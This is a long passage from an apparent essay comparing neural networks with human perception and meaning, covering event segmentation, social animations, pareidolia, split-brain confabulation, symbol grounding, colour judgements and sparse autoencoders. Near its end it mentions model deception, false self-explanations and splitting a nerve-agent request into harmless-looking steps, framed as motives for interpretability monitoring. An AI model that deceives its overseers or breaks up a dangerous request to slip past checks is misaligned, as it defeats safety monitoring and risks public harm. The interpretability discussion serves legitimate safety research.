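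Later versions varied the movement to see what causes this. A widely used set has twelve short animations of two triangles. In some, the triangles drift or bounce without interacting. In others, they act together towards a goal, such as one following the other. In the rest, one triangle reacts to what the other seems to think, by coaxing, mocking or deceiving it. How often viewers use words for intentions depends on the type of movement, according to *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*. *The social brain*, a review, adds that people will credit even a shapeless object with intentions if it appears to move in response to what they do or say. So an object's appearance matters less than whether it moves in response to something else.

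The review also reports that infants expect a moving agent to pursue its goal sensibly, such as by taking the shortest path. In *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021) recorded where rhesus monkeys looked while watching such animations. People look longest at the animations that suggest thoughts, but the monkeys' gaze gave no sign that they attributed thoughts to the shapes. Gaze is indirect evidence, but the result suggests that good eyesight and a social life are not enough for an animal to read stories into moving shapes.

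### Where one event ends

A story has parts, and people divide what they see into parts without being told how. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this by asking viewers to press a key whenever one event ends and another begins. Viewers tend to press at similar moments, and they seem to divide what they see into events even when they have no key to press. *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information* describes experiments in which viewers noticed a missing piece of film faster if it came from a boundary between events. Viewers who saw only the boundaries remembered a film as well as those who saw all of it.

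Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues explain these boundaries by prediction. In their event segmentation theory, which *Organisation of event files* summarises, a viewer keeps a working model of the current event, uses it to predict what comes next and compares the prediction with what happens. When the predictions become bad enough, the viewer replaces the model and experiences a boundary. While a man fills a kettle, his hand, the tap and the water are all fairly predictable. Once the kettle is full, he might fetch a cup or answer the phone, and a model of kettle-filling can't predict which. A self-supervised network that predicts video computes a similar error, so this theory offers the closest parallel between how such networks learn and how people make sense of events.

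In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (2026), Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues from Zacks's group tested two versions of the idea on four videos of everyday activities. Thirty people had marked the boundaries between events, which came about every 21 seconds. The researchers ran two computer models that continually predicted how the scene would develop. One checked whether the event had changed when its error, the distance between the predicted and the observed scene, was large. The other did so when its predictions were uncertain, which it measured by making 32 predictions, each with a random part of its connections switched off, and calculating how widely they differed. Error rises only after something unexpected has happened, but uncertainty can rise beforehand, for example when the kettle is nearly full and the man could do several things next.

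Both models helped predict where people put their boundaries, the uncertainty model more strongly than the error model. Together they explained about 20% of the variation. People's boundaries have a reliability of about 0.6, which limits what any model could explain to 0.6², or 36%, so the two models accounted for a little over half of what was possible. The researchers had adjusted the models to produce about as many boundaries as people do, but matching the number would not by itself make the locations match.

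Nguyen and colleagues also scanned 45 other people watching the videos. Activity near the front of the temporal lobes began to shift about 12 seconds before a boundary, and activity in parietal areas began to shift about 4.5 seconds before. A viewer who knows what the man is trying to do can anticipate when he will finish. The researchers had reason to expect the parietal areas to shift first, with areas that track slow changes updating last. They suggest that a change in the overall idea of what is going on may spread down to the details.

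Exactly what has to fail is still in dispute. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which "Bayesian surprise" predicted people's boundaries better than the improbability of what happened or uncertainty about it did. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the viewer's beliefs. The usual formula is:

surprise = Σ (belief after) × log₂ (belief after / belief before)

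Suppose a viewer is 90% sure that a man at the sink is cooking and 10% sure that he is washing up. Then the man squirts soap into a pan, and the percentages swap. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂ (1/9), or about 2.5 bits. On an untuned television, nobody can predict the next pattern of dots, so prediction error stays high, but surprise stays low because no pattern changes the viewer's beliefs about what is on. A network that detects events by pixel prediction error could therefore register the flicker as an endless series of events.

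Several programs have found the boundaries that people mark between events in ordinary video. *Worth Remembering* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, reports that a method based on surprise beat earlier methods, including some trained on human-marked boundaries, on a standard collection of short clips. The trained methods did slightly better only when the test demanded very exact timing, which is easier for a program that can look ahead. The paper also warns that boundaries in Olympic sports footage depend on knowledge of the particular sport. *Cambrian-S* (2025) also cuts video where a network's prediction error is high, and finds this more useful than cutting where neighbouring frames look different. But it judges the cuts by whether they help the system count things, so it can't show whether people would cut in the same places.

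*Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with a current kind of chatbot. It used about 18,000 clips of roughly ten seconds each. One method asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model trained on text as well as images, to list the boundaries. Another only compared frames, looking for moments when the frames just before are alike and the frames just after are alike, but the two sets differ. This method used no examples of boundaries, though the network that represented the frames had already been trained on ImageNet. Kang and colleagues also had Gemini correct the frame-comparison method's list. The combined score in the table is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the shares in the two preceding columns. To count as correct, a proposed boundary had to fall within about half a second of a human one.

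| Method | Proposed boundaries that matched people's (%) | People's boundaries found (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 85 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Comparing frames | 69 | 75 | 0.72 |
| Comparing frames, then Gemini | 69 | 81 | 0.74 |

The boundaries Gemini marked were usually right, but it missed nearly half of them. A program that did not model what anyone in the clip was doing found many more. The best method trained on boundaries marked by people scored 0.80.

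Gemini did better at judging boundaries that had already been proposed. Kang and colleagues took 100 candidate boundaries, half of which Gemini had accepted, from long videos filmed by people wearing cameras, and asked ten people to accept or reject each one. They scored Gemini and each person against the human majority, using a measure like κ in which 0 is chance agreement. Gemini scored 0.39, sixth of the eleven judges, and the people averaged 0.42. On the 23 candidates where the people were unanimous, Gemini agreed with them 87% of the time. Its judgements were therefore about as typical as one person's, but the people agreed with each other only modestly, and these results cover only one model and 100 moments.

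Language models can also divide stories into events much as people do. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023) gave GPT-3 much the same instructions as human participants. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) found that GPT-4 came closer to people's boundaries than LLaMA 3.0 did. *The “Naturalistic Free Recall” dataset* notes that a prompted model's boundaries can be closer to the average reader's than an individual reader's are. Averaging removes individual quirks, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people may have something like an average built in. The writer has also already done some of the segmenting, for example by deciding what to leave out between breakfast and the train, and probably by starting a new paragraph there.

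So people and programs do agree about boundaries, but this is weak evidence that they would tell the same story, because a boundary is only a point in time. When the fox stops at the coop, a person may mark a boundary because it has reached its goal, and a program may mark one because the movement stopped. *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* lists changes in intentions, goals and causes among the things that lead people to mark boundaries, along with changes in objects, places and directions of movement. In most videos, several of these change together. A better test would separate them, for example by showing a man who runs for a bus, misses it and keeps running because he has decided to jog to work.

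### Social scenes

Other tests are about what is going on between people, not just when it changes. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 networks with human ratings of 250 three-second clips. The ratings covered how far apart the people were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating or acting jointly, and how pleasant and intense the scene was. For each network, the researchers trained a readout on 200 clips to predict the ratings and tested it on the other 50.

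A network trained on images always did best on the size of the scene, the distance between people and whether they faced each other, while a language model did best on every rating of actions, interaction and emotion. The language models received only sentences in which people who had watched a clip described its "actions and interactions". Those people had already done the seeing and much of the interpreting, so the result mainly shows that one sentence from a person can hold more information about a social scene than a vision network extracts from the picture.

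Image networks trained with and without labels predicted the ratings equally well. The video networks beat the image networks only on communication, pleasantness and intensity, though Garcia and colleagues tested just eight video networks. The researchers also compared the networks with fMRI scans. Many vision networks predicted activity in the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, as well as the noise in the data allowed. Earlier comparisons had also found good matches there. The vision networks did much worse in the lateral stream, a set of areas that respond to moving bodies and social interaction. The language models also predicted those areas poorly, which suggests that captions record the conclusion a person reached but not much about how the brain reached it.

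One thing the vision networks may lack is information about people's bodies. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) argues that people judge interactions partly from the positions of bodies in three dimensions, such as which way each person is facing, and that most vision networks do not represent this. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), a network that first learned to tell animate things from inanimate ones, and then to predict what they would do, was more accurate and needed less data than one that learned both together. So a learner may develop useful concepts of agents through prediction more easily if it starts with a basic one, such as animacy.

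Animations of simple shapes have no faces, clothes or rooms from which a network might guess the answer. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 such animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two trapezoids move around a space with walls, balls and a landmark in each corner. Unlike the triangles in the original film, each trapezoid has a goal assigned by the program that moves it, such as taking a ball to a corner or stopping the other trapezoid from doing so. A viewer's answer can therefore be right or wrong. People named the correct goal 78% of the time and the correct relation (friendly, neutral or hostile) 89% of the time.

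Ying and colleagues compared people with a model called SIMPLE, which works by trying out explanations. It supposes that each shape has a certain goal, strength and attitude to the other, simulates how the shapes would then move, and measures the total distance between the simulated paths and the real ones. The probability of the real movement under that explanation is proportional to:

e^(−β × total distance)

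Here β is a constant that sets how heavily errors count. Suppose β is 1 and two shapes are pulling on one ball. If the simulation assumes they want the ball in the same corner, its ball moves smoothly, which matches the real motion poorly, and the distance is 5. If it assumes they want different corners, its ball jerks about as the real one does, and the distance is 2. The formula gives 0.007 for the first explanation and 0.135 for the second. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the shapes want different corners is now 0.135/0.142, or about 95%.

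SIMPLE's judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while every alternative model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed below 0.6. SocialGNN was trained on these animations with the correct answers supplied, but when two shapes competed for a ball, it never identified the relation correctly and often classified it as cooperation. Two shapes stuck to the same ball move together, so a model that relies on patterns of movement has little basis for classifying them as competitors.

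However, SIMPLE received the exact path of every object instead of a video, and its makers had built in physics and the idea that agents plan. Even with these advantages, it got only 59% of goals right in the competitions, compared with 76% for people. Ying and colleagues accept that it is too slow to explain how people see a quarrel at a glance, and suggest that a fast network could learn to imitate its answers. The experiment is good evidence that people's judgements take account of causes and purposes, but it doesn't show whether a network could learn to do so from enough video.

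Current vision-language models, though trained on many stories about jealousy and deceit, may still not see such a story in moving shapes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed the triangle animations to nine of these models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three other language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. On the clips of coaxing, mocking and deceiving, the nine models averaged 2.31, while typical adults in a 2002 study averaged 4.3. The models averaged 1.97 on the clips where the triangles only pursue simple goals, such as following, so they attributed only slightly more intention to triangles that coax, mock or deceive.

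The comparison is not quite fair. People watched a film, but the models got 16 stills from each clip of about 20 seconds, so a quick shiver or a hesitation could fall between two frames. The adults' scores also came from human raters. But when Zhang and colleagues gave four of the models the frames in reverse order, the average scores hardly changed. Reversing the events usually changes a story, so this suggests that the models were describing a kind of movement and not a sequence of events. In one respect the models' descriptions were more accurate than people's, since the triangles in these clips have no intentions. This test measures whether a model infers intentions from movement as people do, while Ying's measures whether the inferences are correct.

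Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could use what a character knows. In a picture of a table with three blocks, a screen hides the largest block from a "director" on the far side. He asks for the largest block to be moved, so he must mean the largest one he can see. The models correctly listed the blocks visible to him 71% of the time, but moved the correct block only 12% of the time. Seven of the nine models never moved the correct block, and Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. Making the models first say what the director could see raised the average for moving the correct block to 59%. People also find it easier to say what someone else can see than to act on it. The gap was about 44 percentage points for adults in earlier studies, compared with 59 for the models. The models' failure resembles the human one, but it shows that a model can identify a fact that a story depends on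 and still not use it.

### Faces in things

People also find meaning where there is none, such as a startled face in an electrical socket. Psychologists call this pareidolia. Face-detection programs sometimes detect faces in objects too. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) presents a collection of such photographs with human-annotated faces, along with experiments on modern face detectors. The results suggest that learning to detect animal faces may partly explain pareidolia. This makes sense because a detector that must recognize owls and cats as well as people has to accept a much looser arrangement of eyes and mouth, which more objects will match.

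To that extent, a person and a detector could make the same mistake for the same reason. But people may also be quick to see faces because missing one can be harmful. If overlooking a real face is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to react whenever the chance of a face is above about 1%. Engineers choose a detector's threshold, so they could lower it until the detector reports faces as often as a person does, even though its mistakes have no consequences for it.

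How people interpret the face is a separate question. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) uses 4,536 of the photographs, with annotations recording whether people saw something human, an animal, a cartoon character or a monster. It sets out a test of why a vision model labels such a face human. The model is also shown three control images from the same photograph that lack the face-like arrangement. If it labels those human too, the arrangement was not the cause. Feather and colleagues' metamers are a reason for including these controls, since networks confidently labelled images in which people saw only noise. A person who sees a face in the socket usually knows that it is a socket, and finds it funny for that reason.

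### The shovel and the chicken coop

One patient invented a story to explain his own choices. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards each half received only what appeared on the opposite side of his view, and only the left half could speak. Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed the left half a chicken claw and the right half a snowy scene, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* reports that when they asked him why, he didn't admit that he didn't know. His left half had not seen the snow, and he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

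Other cases followed the same pattern. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who stood up because the right half of his brain had read the words "stand up", then explained that he needed to stretch. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* reports that he and his colleagues think the interpreter depends on both language and inference. The evidence comes from people who had an unusual operation, so it can't show how often the rest of us invent explanations like this. Although the story about the coop is false, it is a good one by the usual standards because it links the objects by cause and purpose.

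A network trained only on video gives no reasons, so it cannot make this mistake, but a language model can make it by giving a plausible but false account of why it chose an answer. The cause need not be the same as in the patient, whose speaking half of the brain had lost its connection to the half that made the choice. In a language model, one network produces both the answer and the explanation, so information about the real cause may still be available. But next-word training favors the sort of reason that people write down, whether or not it explains the model's choice. A system in which one network picks a picture and a separate language model explains the choice would be much closer to the patient.

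Gazzaniga could tell that the explanation was false only because he had chosen the pictures and knew which half of the brain had seen the snow. Researchers can test a network the same way by giving it a known cause for its answer, such as a snowy background they have trained it to associate with shovels, and checking whether the explanation mentions the snow.

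## What it takes for a pattern to mean something

When a network and a person organise the same pictures alike, it is tempting to conclude that the pictures mean the same to both. This conclusion is the fourth of the five claims, and it needs two premises:

1. The network's representation has the same structure as the person's.
2. If two representations have the same structure, they mean the same thing.

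The evidence supports the first premise for broad divisions among everyday photographs, but much less for finer ones. Even a perfect match would show that the network means what the person means only if the second premise is also true. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as meaning.

### Four senses of meaning

People use the word "mean" in at least four senses, which a smoke alarm can illustrate. In the first, the alarm means smoke because its signal correlates with smoke, just as dark clouds mean rain. Nearly everything means something in this sense, since most events have causes.

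The alarm's signal may also refer to smoke, or be about it. A good test is whether the signal can be wrong. People call it a false alarm when steam from the shower sets it off, but they don't call dark clouds false when no rain follows.

A signal guides use if someone or something acts on it, as when a fire alarm wakes a household. The fire also matters to the people asleep upstairs, who could die in it, but not to the alarm.

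In a DINO network, some pattern of activity correlates with dogs, and a readout can use that pattern. The dispute is about whether the pattern also refers to dogs, and whether anything matters to the network.

### Why structure is cheap

The classic objection to relying on structure is a reply to Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1927 that people can know the structure of the world beyond their perceptions but nothing else about it. The mathematician Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would leave them knowing almost nothing about that world.

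Newman began by defining "same structure". If you draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the people and the dots have the same structure. This is because each person has a dot, and two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. The dots don't have to resemble people, and the lines don't have to resemble the relation of knowing someone.

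In one of Newman's examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. A map of these acquaintances is a ring of four dots. We can give a fork, a stamp, a pebble and a key the same structure by declaring that the fork goes with the stamp, the stamp with the pebble, the pebble with the key and the key with the fork. We could do the same with any four objects. So if we know only that some relation gives a collection a certain structure, we know little more than how many things are in it.

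Newman's conclusion is disputed. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, finds that on one of two readings of Russell, our knowledge is far from trivial. Newman accepted that a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a definite relation, such as acquaintance. Researchers who use RSA also compare definite relations, and they often find that these differ between networks and people, so the first premise is a substantial claim.

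But Newman's point still counts against the second premise. Suppose a network's patterns for a cat and a dog are 2 units apart, those for the dog and a car are 8 apart, and those for the cat and the car are 9 apart. Three villages whose distances from one another are 2, 8 and 9 kilometres have the same structure. If structure were enough for meaning, the network's patterns would be about the villages as much as about the animals and the car. Even within one subject, structure may not determine which part stands for what. The ring of dots fits the four acquaintances in eight ways, because it can start with any of the four people and go round in either direction. A large, irregular structure might fit each subject in only one way, but it could still fit several quite different subjects.

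Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) come to the same conclusion about language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They cite studies in which a model's representations of cities preserve some geography and its representations of colour words preserve some relations among colours. They think such a match can contribute to meaning but cannot supply it alone. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", which don't refer to anything in the world and may get their whole meaning from their relations to other words.

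### Getting out of the dictionary

A pattern needs a connection to the world to mean something. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads her to more characters, but never to an actual horse or river. Harnad was writing about older programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the same point to text, which it calls ungrounded.

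In a newer version, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the octopus always succeeds. Theirs is the better test because it addresses whether the messages would have meaning of their own even if they were always appropriate.

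Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the senses. A learner would keep copies of the shapes that objects project onto its sensors, and the features that distinguish one category from another, and attach names to these. He thought neural networks might be good at finding the features. On this proposal, a network trained on photographs has sensory input to attach names to, which a network trained only on text lacks. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a conversation between Harnad and GPT-4, he adds that there would be no grounding problem if words resembled their objects, because the resemblance would link them. Newman's argument makes this doubtful, at least for resemblance of structure.

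Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's proposal links one representation to another without explaining how either is about the world. To show this, they imagine a network trained to predict what comes next in millions of recordings, each made by an implant that captures everything a person sees, hears and does. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick far more richly than any language model does. But it would still be working from recordings, just as a language model works from text.

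The thought experiment shows that adding more senses does not automatically solve the problem, but they may still make a difference. As Coelho Mollo and Millière accept, sensory recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, and a photograph of a fox depends on the fox more directly than a sentence about one.

### Causes and functions

Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan have tried to explain reference without assuming that anything already has meaning. Theories in this tradition usually combine a causal connection, like the one that makes smoke a sign of fire, with a function that an internal state acquired through evolution or learning. The causal connection isn't enough by itself because it doesn't explain how a state can misrepresent something. The function helps explain this. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges because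 doing so helped the animal's ancestors. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its evolved function, so its firing can count as a mistake under these theories.

A state can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow is nearly always wrong about predators, but a false alarm harms it far less than failing to notice a fox. Its alarm state still represents predators, because its function is to detect them.

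Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions. The causal connection runs through people. Someone sees a fox and writes about it, and the text affects the model. This connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it because they learned the word from others.

The function is harder to find because the model is trained to predict words, and whether a prediction is right depends only on the text. Developers usually train chatbots further on people's rankings of their answers, with truthfulness as one of the criteria. This training strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that those states have acquired a function that depends on how the world is. They suggest more tentatively that word prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A network trained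 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello appears to have formed an internal record of the board, which helped it predict legal moves.

By this standard, a network trained on pictures may have a weaker claim than a chatbot to refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this of CLIP, because matching pictures with captions gives it no obvious standard of truth about the world. The same reasoning applies to DINO, whose loss rewards agreement between pieces of a photograph. If DINO represents a dog and a hearthrug alike, that may not count as an error under this loss. A possible counterexample is Aw and colleagues' network, which may have to keep track of objects to predict how they will move, much as the Othello network kept track of the board. Engineers also keep the versions of a network that recognise things best, and this selection might give its states a function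 too.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) replies that the theory became credible by explaining animals whose states evolved for feeding and fleeing. Language models are selected for producing suitable language, so he thinks their connection with the world derives from the people who rate them. His argument can be taken further, because a rater who doesn't know the answer will reward whatever sounds right. The state that training strengthens may then have the function of producing text that sounds right. This looks like the best objection to the argument from human ratings, though that argument could still hold where raters check the facts.

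The objection is weaker against systems that learn by acting. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite robots whose training combines images, language and movements. At least some of a robot's internal states persist because they help it choose actions that succeed, and success at a task such as picking up a cup doesn't depend on anybody's opinion.

Another objection is that the theory makes reference too easy. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that people also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they claim little more for reference than that. Cells that detect edges don't understand edges, and a language model could refer to foxes without understanding anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what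 reference would then add. Reference would at least allow the model to be wrong about foxes, not just about which word comes next.

They also note in the post that a system might refer to things people have no concept for, because its training rewarded different things from those that evolution and upbringing reward in people. On their account, then, a network's states could have meanings that differ from ours.

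### Something at stake

Cojocariu defines grounding differently, as an organism's "structured, concern-laden encounter with the world", and he finds it even in creatures that have no representations. His view is close to enactivism, which the philosophers Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have done much to develop. Enactivists start from the fact that a living thing has to keep itself alive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar treats it as food, and the sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it. Enactivists call this sense-making and think human meaning grows out of it.

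A network has no comparable needs. If its loss is high, the training program changes its weights, but it is hard to see how the network is worse off. Enactivists therefore have a strong case that nothing matters to a network. The woman at the window might hope that the hens escape, but nothing in a network's training gives it a reason to care whether they do.

Enactivists have a weaker case about reference. An astronomer can refer to a galaxy that makes no difference to her life. An enactivist can answer that her ability to refer developed in a living body with needs, and that a language model's did not. But the model's training text also came from people with needs, so the disagreement is about whether a connection inherited from other people is enough for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world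 differs substantially from the human case. The astronomer relies on other people for some of her knowledge, such as what uranium is, but she has also handled many ordinary objects, such as cups, herself.

Robots raise a further problem for enactivists. A robot that has to find a charger before its battery runs out seems to need electricity in roughly the way a bacterium needs sugar. Enactivists can reply that the bacterium continually rebuilds itself and will fall apart if it stops, while a robot with a dead battery can be recharged later. This difference is real, but enactivists still have to explain why meaning should depend on it.

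Cojocariu argues that no test in language can distinguish real grounding from a great enough mastery of language. If he is right, we can't tell from a model's fluent remarks about hunger whether it has anything at stake.

### Colour

Colour is a hard case because structure is so important to it. Part of being orange is lying between red and yellow. If having the same structure is ever enough for having the same meaning outside logic, we would expect it to be enough for colour.

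*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and two language models judge differences between 93 colours. 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated pairs of colours from 0 to 7 by how different the two looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from hex codes, the strings of letters and digits that specify a colour on a web page.

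The researchers then had a program match the colours in two sets of ratings using only the distances between colours, as Takahashi and colleagues did for objects. The program looks for the matching with the smallest total mismatch. If it matches two colours that are 0.4 apart in people's ratings with two that are 0.7 apart in GPT-4's, it adds (0.4 − 0.7)², or 0.09, to the total. The table compares each set of ratings with those of people who have typical colour vision. RGB and LAB are standard formulas for measuring differences between colours, and LAB is meant to follow human perception.

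| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5 |
| Red-green colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4's result is remarkable, and the formulas' low scores suggest it was not simply applying one of them to the codes. However, the LAB formula correlates with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does but gets only 4 matches, so a small difference in likeness can change the number of matches a lot. This may be because colours form something like a ring, which a program can easily match the wrong way round when the fit is slightly off.

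The study compared only the answers that GPT-4 and people gave, and Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. The prompt also referred to colours that "people described", so the model may have been predicting what people would say. It could have learned to do this from the many texts that discuss which colours look alike, and possibly also from pictures.

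The last row of the table is the most damaging to the second premise. In similarity structure, GPT-4 is far closer to people with typical vision than colour-blind people are. But when a colour-blind driver says that the light was red, he means the same colour his passengers mean by "red". *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* notes that colour-blind people can name colours even though they have never seen some of them as others do. Two people can therefore refer to the same colour without sharing a similarity structure, presumably because both learned the word from a community that uses it for that colour.

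People blind from birth are a closer comparison for a language model, because they learn about colours mainly from what others say. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about the causes of colour. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other manufactured things. One would expect this if blind people partly work out a thing's colour from the reasons for it, because the colour of a manufactured thing such as a mug can be arbitrary.

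Blind people's knowledge also has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them, so knowing that a banana is yellow did not lead them to group it with a lemon. The differences between blind and sighted people aren't confined to colour, since in another study only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

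These cases suggest that reference, understanding and experience have different requirements. A blind person who says that blood is red refers to red, so reference does not require having seen the color. A language model might also refer to red if it has the right kind of causal connections and training, but its similarity ratings do not establish that it does.

Understanding is a matter of degree, and similarity ratings test only a small part of it. Someone who can explain why a stop sign should be a conspicuous colour, and can predict what happens if it fades, understands more than someone who only knows that red is near orange. Researchers could ask a language model for such explanations, but they would also need to check, as in the sorting task, whether it uses colour when nobody mentions it.

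The blind person knows much about how colours relate to each other, but she has never seen red. So this knowledge is not enough to give someone the experience of colour, and GPT-4's ratings are not evidence that it has that experience.

### Experience and moral status

How much a closer match would show about consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Functionalists think a state is an experience because of what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes an animal withdraw, protect the wound and avoid the same thing in future. For a functionalist, a match between representations is relevant but incomplete evidence, because it shows that two systems tell the same things apart but not whether they use those differences in the same way. RSA would give a network the same score even if its later layers ignored the matching pattern.

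Structuralists about experience think that what it is like to see red depends on how red relates to other colours, so a match between a network's colour relations and people's matters most to them. But here too, a match is easy to produce. A spreadsheet of people's own ratings would match all 93 colours, and nobody thinks that a spreadsheet sees red. A structuralist can reply that only relations among experiences count. But then a match can't show that a network has experiences. It could help describe them only if researchers had some other reason to believe they exist.

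On biological views, consciousness depends on something about living bodies or brains, such as their chemistry or the way they keep themselves alive. A matching pattern in a computer would then give us little reason to think the computer is conscious. These views fit the fact that all uncontroversial examples of consciousness are animals, but their defenders still have to say which biological property matters and why. Kryszak raises a version of this problem when he asks how the voltages and chemicals in our brains acquire meaning. It is hard to be confident that computers lack whatever gives brain activity meaning if no one can say what that is.

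Many philosophers think that moral status depends on whether a being can suffer, or on whether things can go well or badly for it. Similarity ratings for colours have almost no bearing on either. A language model's ratings for pains may not be much better evidence, because it could learn from text that a burn is more like a scald than like a headache, just as a blind person learns that red is more like orange than like green. Finding such a pattern in a network trained without human text would be more interesting, because the network could not have copied it. Researchers would still have to show that the pattern played a role in the network similar to the one pain plays in an animal.

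A poor match with human perception doesn't count against moral status either. Dogs see colours roughly as people with red-green colour blindness do, and nobody thinks this makes it less wrong to kick one.

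## Reading a network's features in human terms

An engineer can use a network's feature as a measuring instrument without deciding whether the feature means anything to the network, but she needs to know what it responds to and how often it is wrong. She often has only a short label written by a program, such as "deception".

Safety researchers want such features because a system's output may not reveal a problem. A chatbot's lie can read just like an honest answer, and someone who wants to make a nerve agent can break the request into steps that look like chemistry homework. If one feature responds to deception and another to dangerous chemistry, engineers could set an alarm for when either becomes active. They could also switch a feature off and see how the system's behaviour changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes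 a larger hope that a complete list of a model's features would let people check claims such as "a model will never lie".

### From activity to a label

Engineers could search a language model for a deception unit much as Le and colleagues searched for a cat unit, but single units often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction. For example, three properties can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The activity points in a property's direction when only that property is present, but if all three are equally present, they cancel out and the activity looks the same as when none is. Superposition therefore works only if few properties are present at once.

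A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions from the activity of the first:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = Σ (x − x̂)² + λ Σ |z|

Here x is the first network's activity at one layer, for one word or part of a word. The first line turns x into z, a much longer list of numbers, each giving the activity of one feature. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line reconstructs x by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of D, weighted by z. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to lower the loss, which penalises reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features. Olshausen and Field used nearly the same loss for photographs.

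Producing a labelled feature takes five steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activity at one layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 500 million words and parts of words.
2. They train the sparse autoencoder on this activity. In that study's main tests, x had 2,304 numbers and z had 73,728.
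3. For each feature, they collect the texts on which it is most active.
4. A language model reads these texts and writes a description of what they share.
5. A language model receives the description and some new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is the share of correct predictions.

Nobody has to look at the feature at any point, which is how researchers can label tens of thousands of them.

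### What a sparse autoencoder prefers to find

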